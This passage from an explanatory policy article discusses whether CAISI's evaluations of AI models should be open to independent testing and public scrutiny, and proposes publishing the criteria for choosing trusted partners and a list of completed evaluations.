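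Independent testing would give an auditor something to compare with CAISI's conclusions. If outside researchers repeatedly found a danger in released models that CAISI had missed, they could raise an alarm, which secrecy usually prevents. They could not do this for a model that a company had shared only with the government.

A more basic objection is that the public is entitled to the reasons for a decision, even when the auditor is good. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that decisions about AI safety have immense public consequences and that officials should explain them in public. AP contrasted AI with cars, noting that the US government runs crash tests and shares the data. Unlike crash-test data, some AI test results might help an attacker, so the comparison supports publishing many AI results but not all of them.

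AI evaluations may become more secret. CAISI could share its findings because it is a civilian agency, but analysts cited by Hindustan Times thought it was unlikely to keep doing so if security agencies gained more control. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. Publishing them would let a rejected company or an auditor check whether officials had applied the criteria fairly, without revealing any test results.

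CAISI could also publish a list of its completed evaluations, giving the model, dates and general subjects of each. It might have to delay an entry until the company released the model. Outsiders could use the list to see if CAISI had skipped a major model or never tested for a particular danger, and could ask an auditor to find out why.
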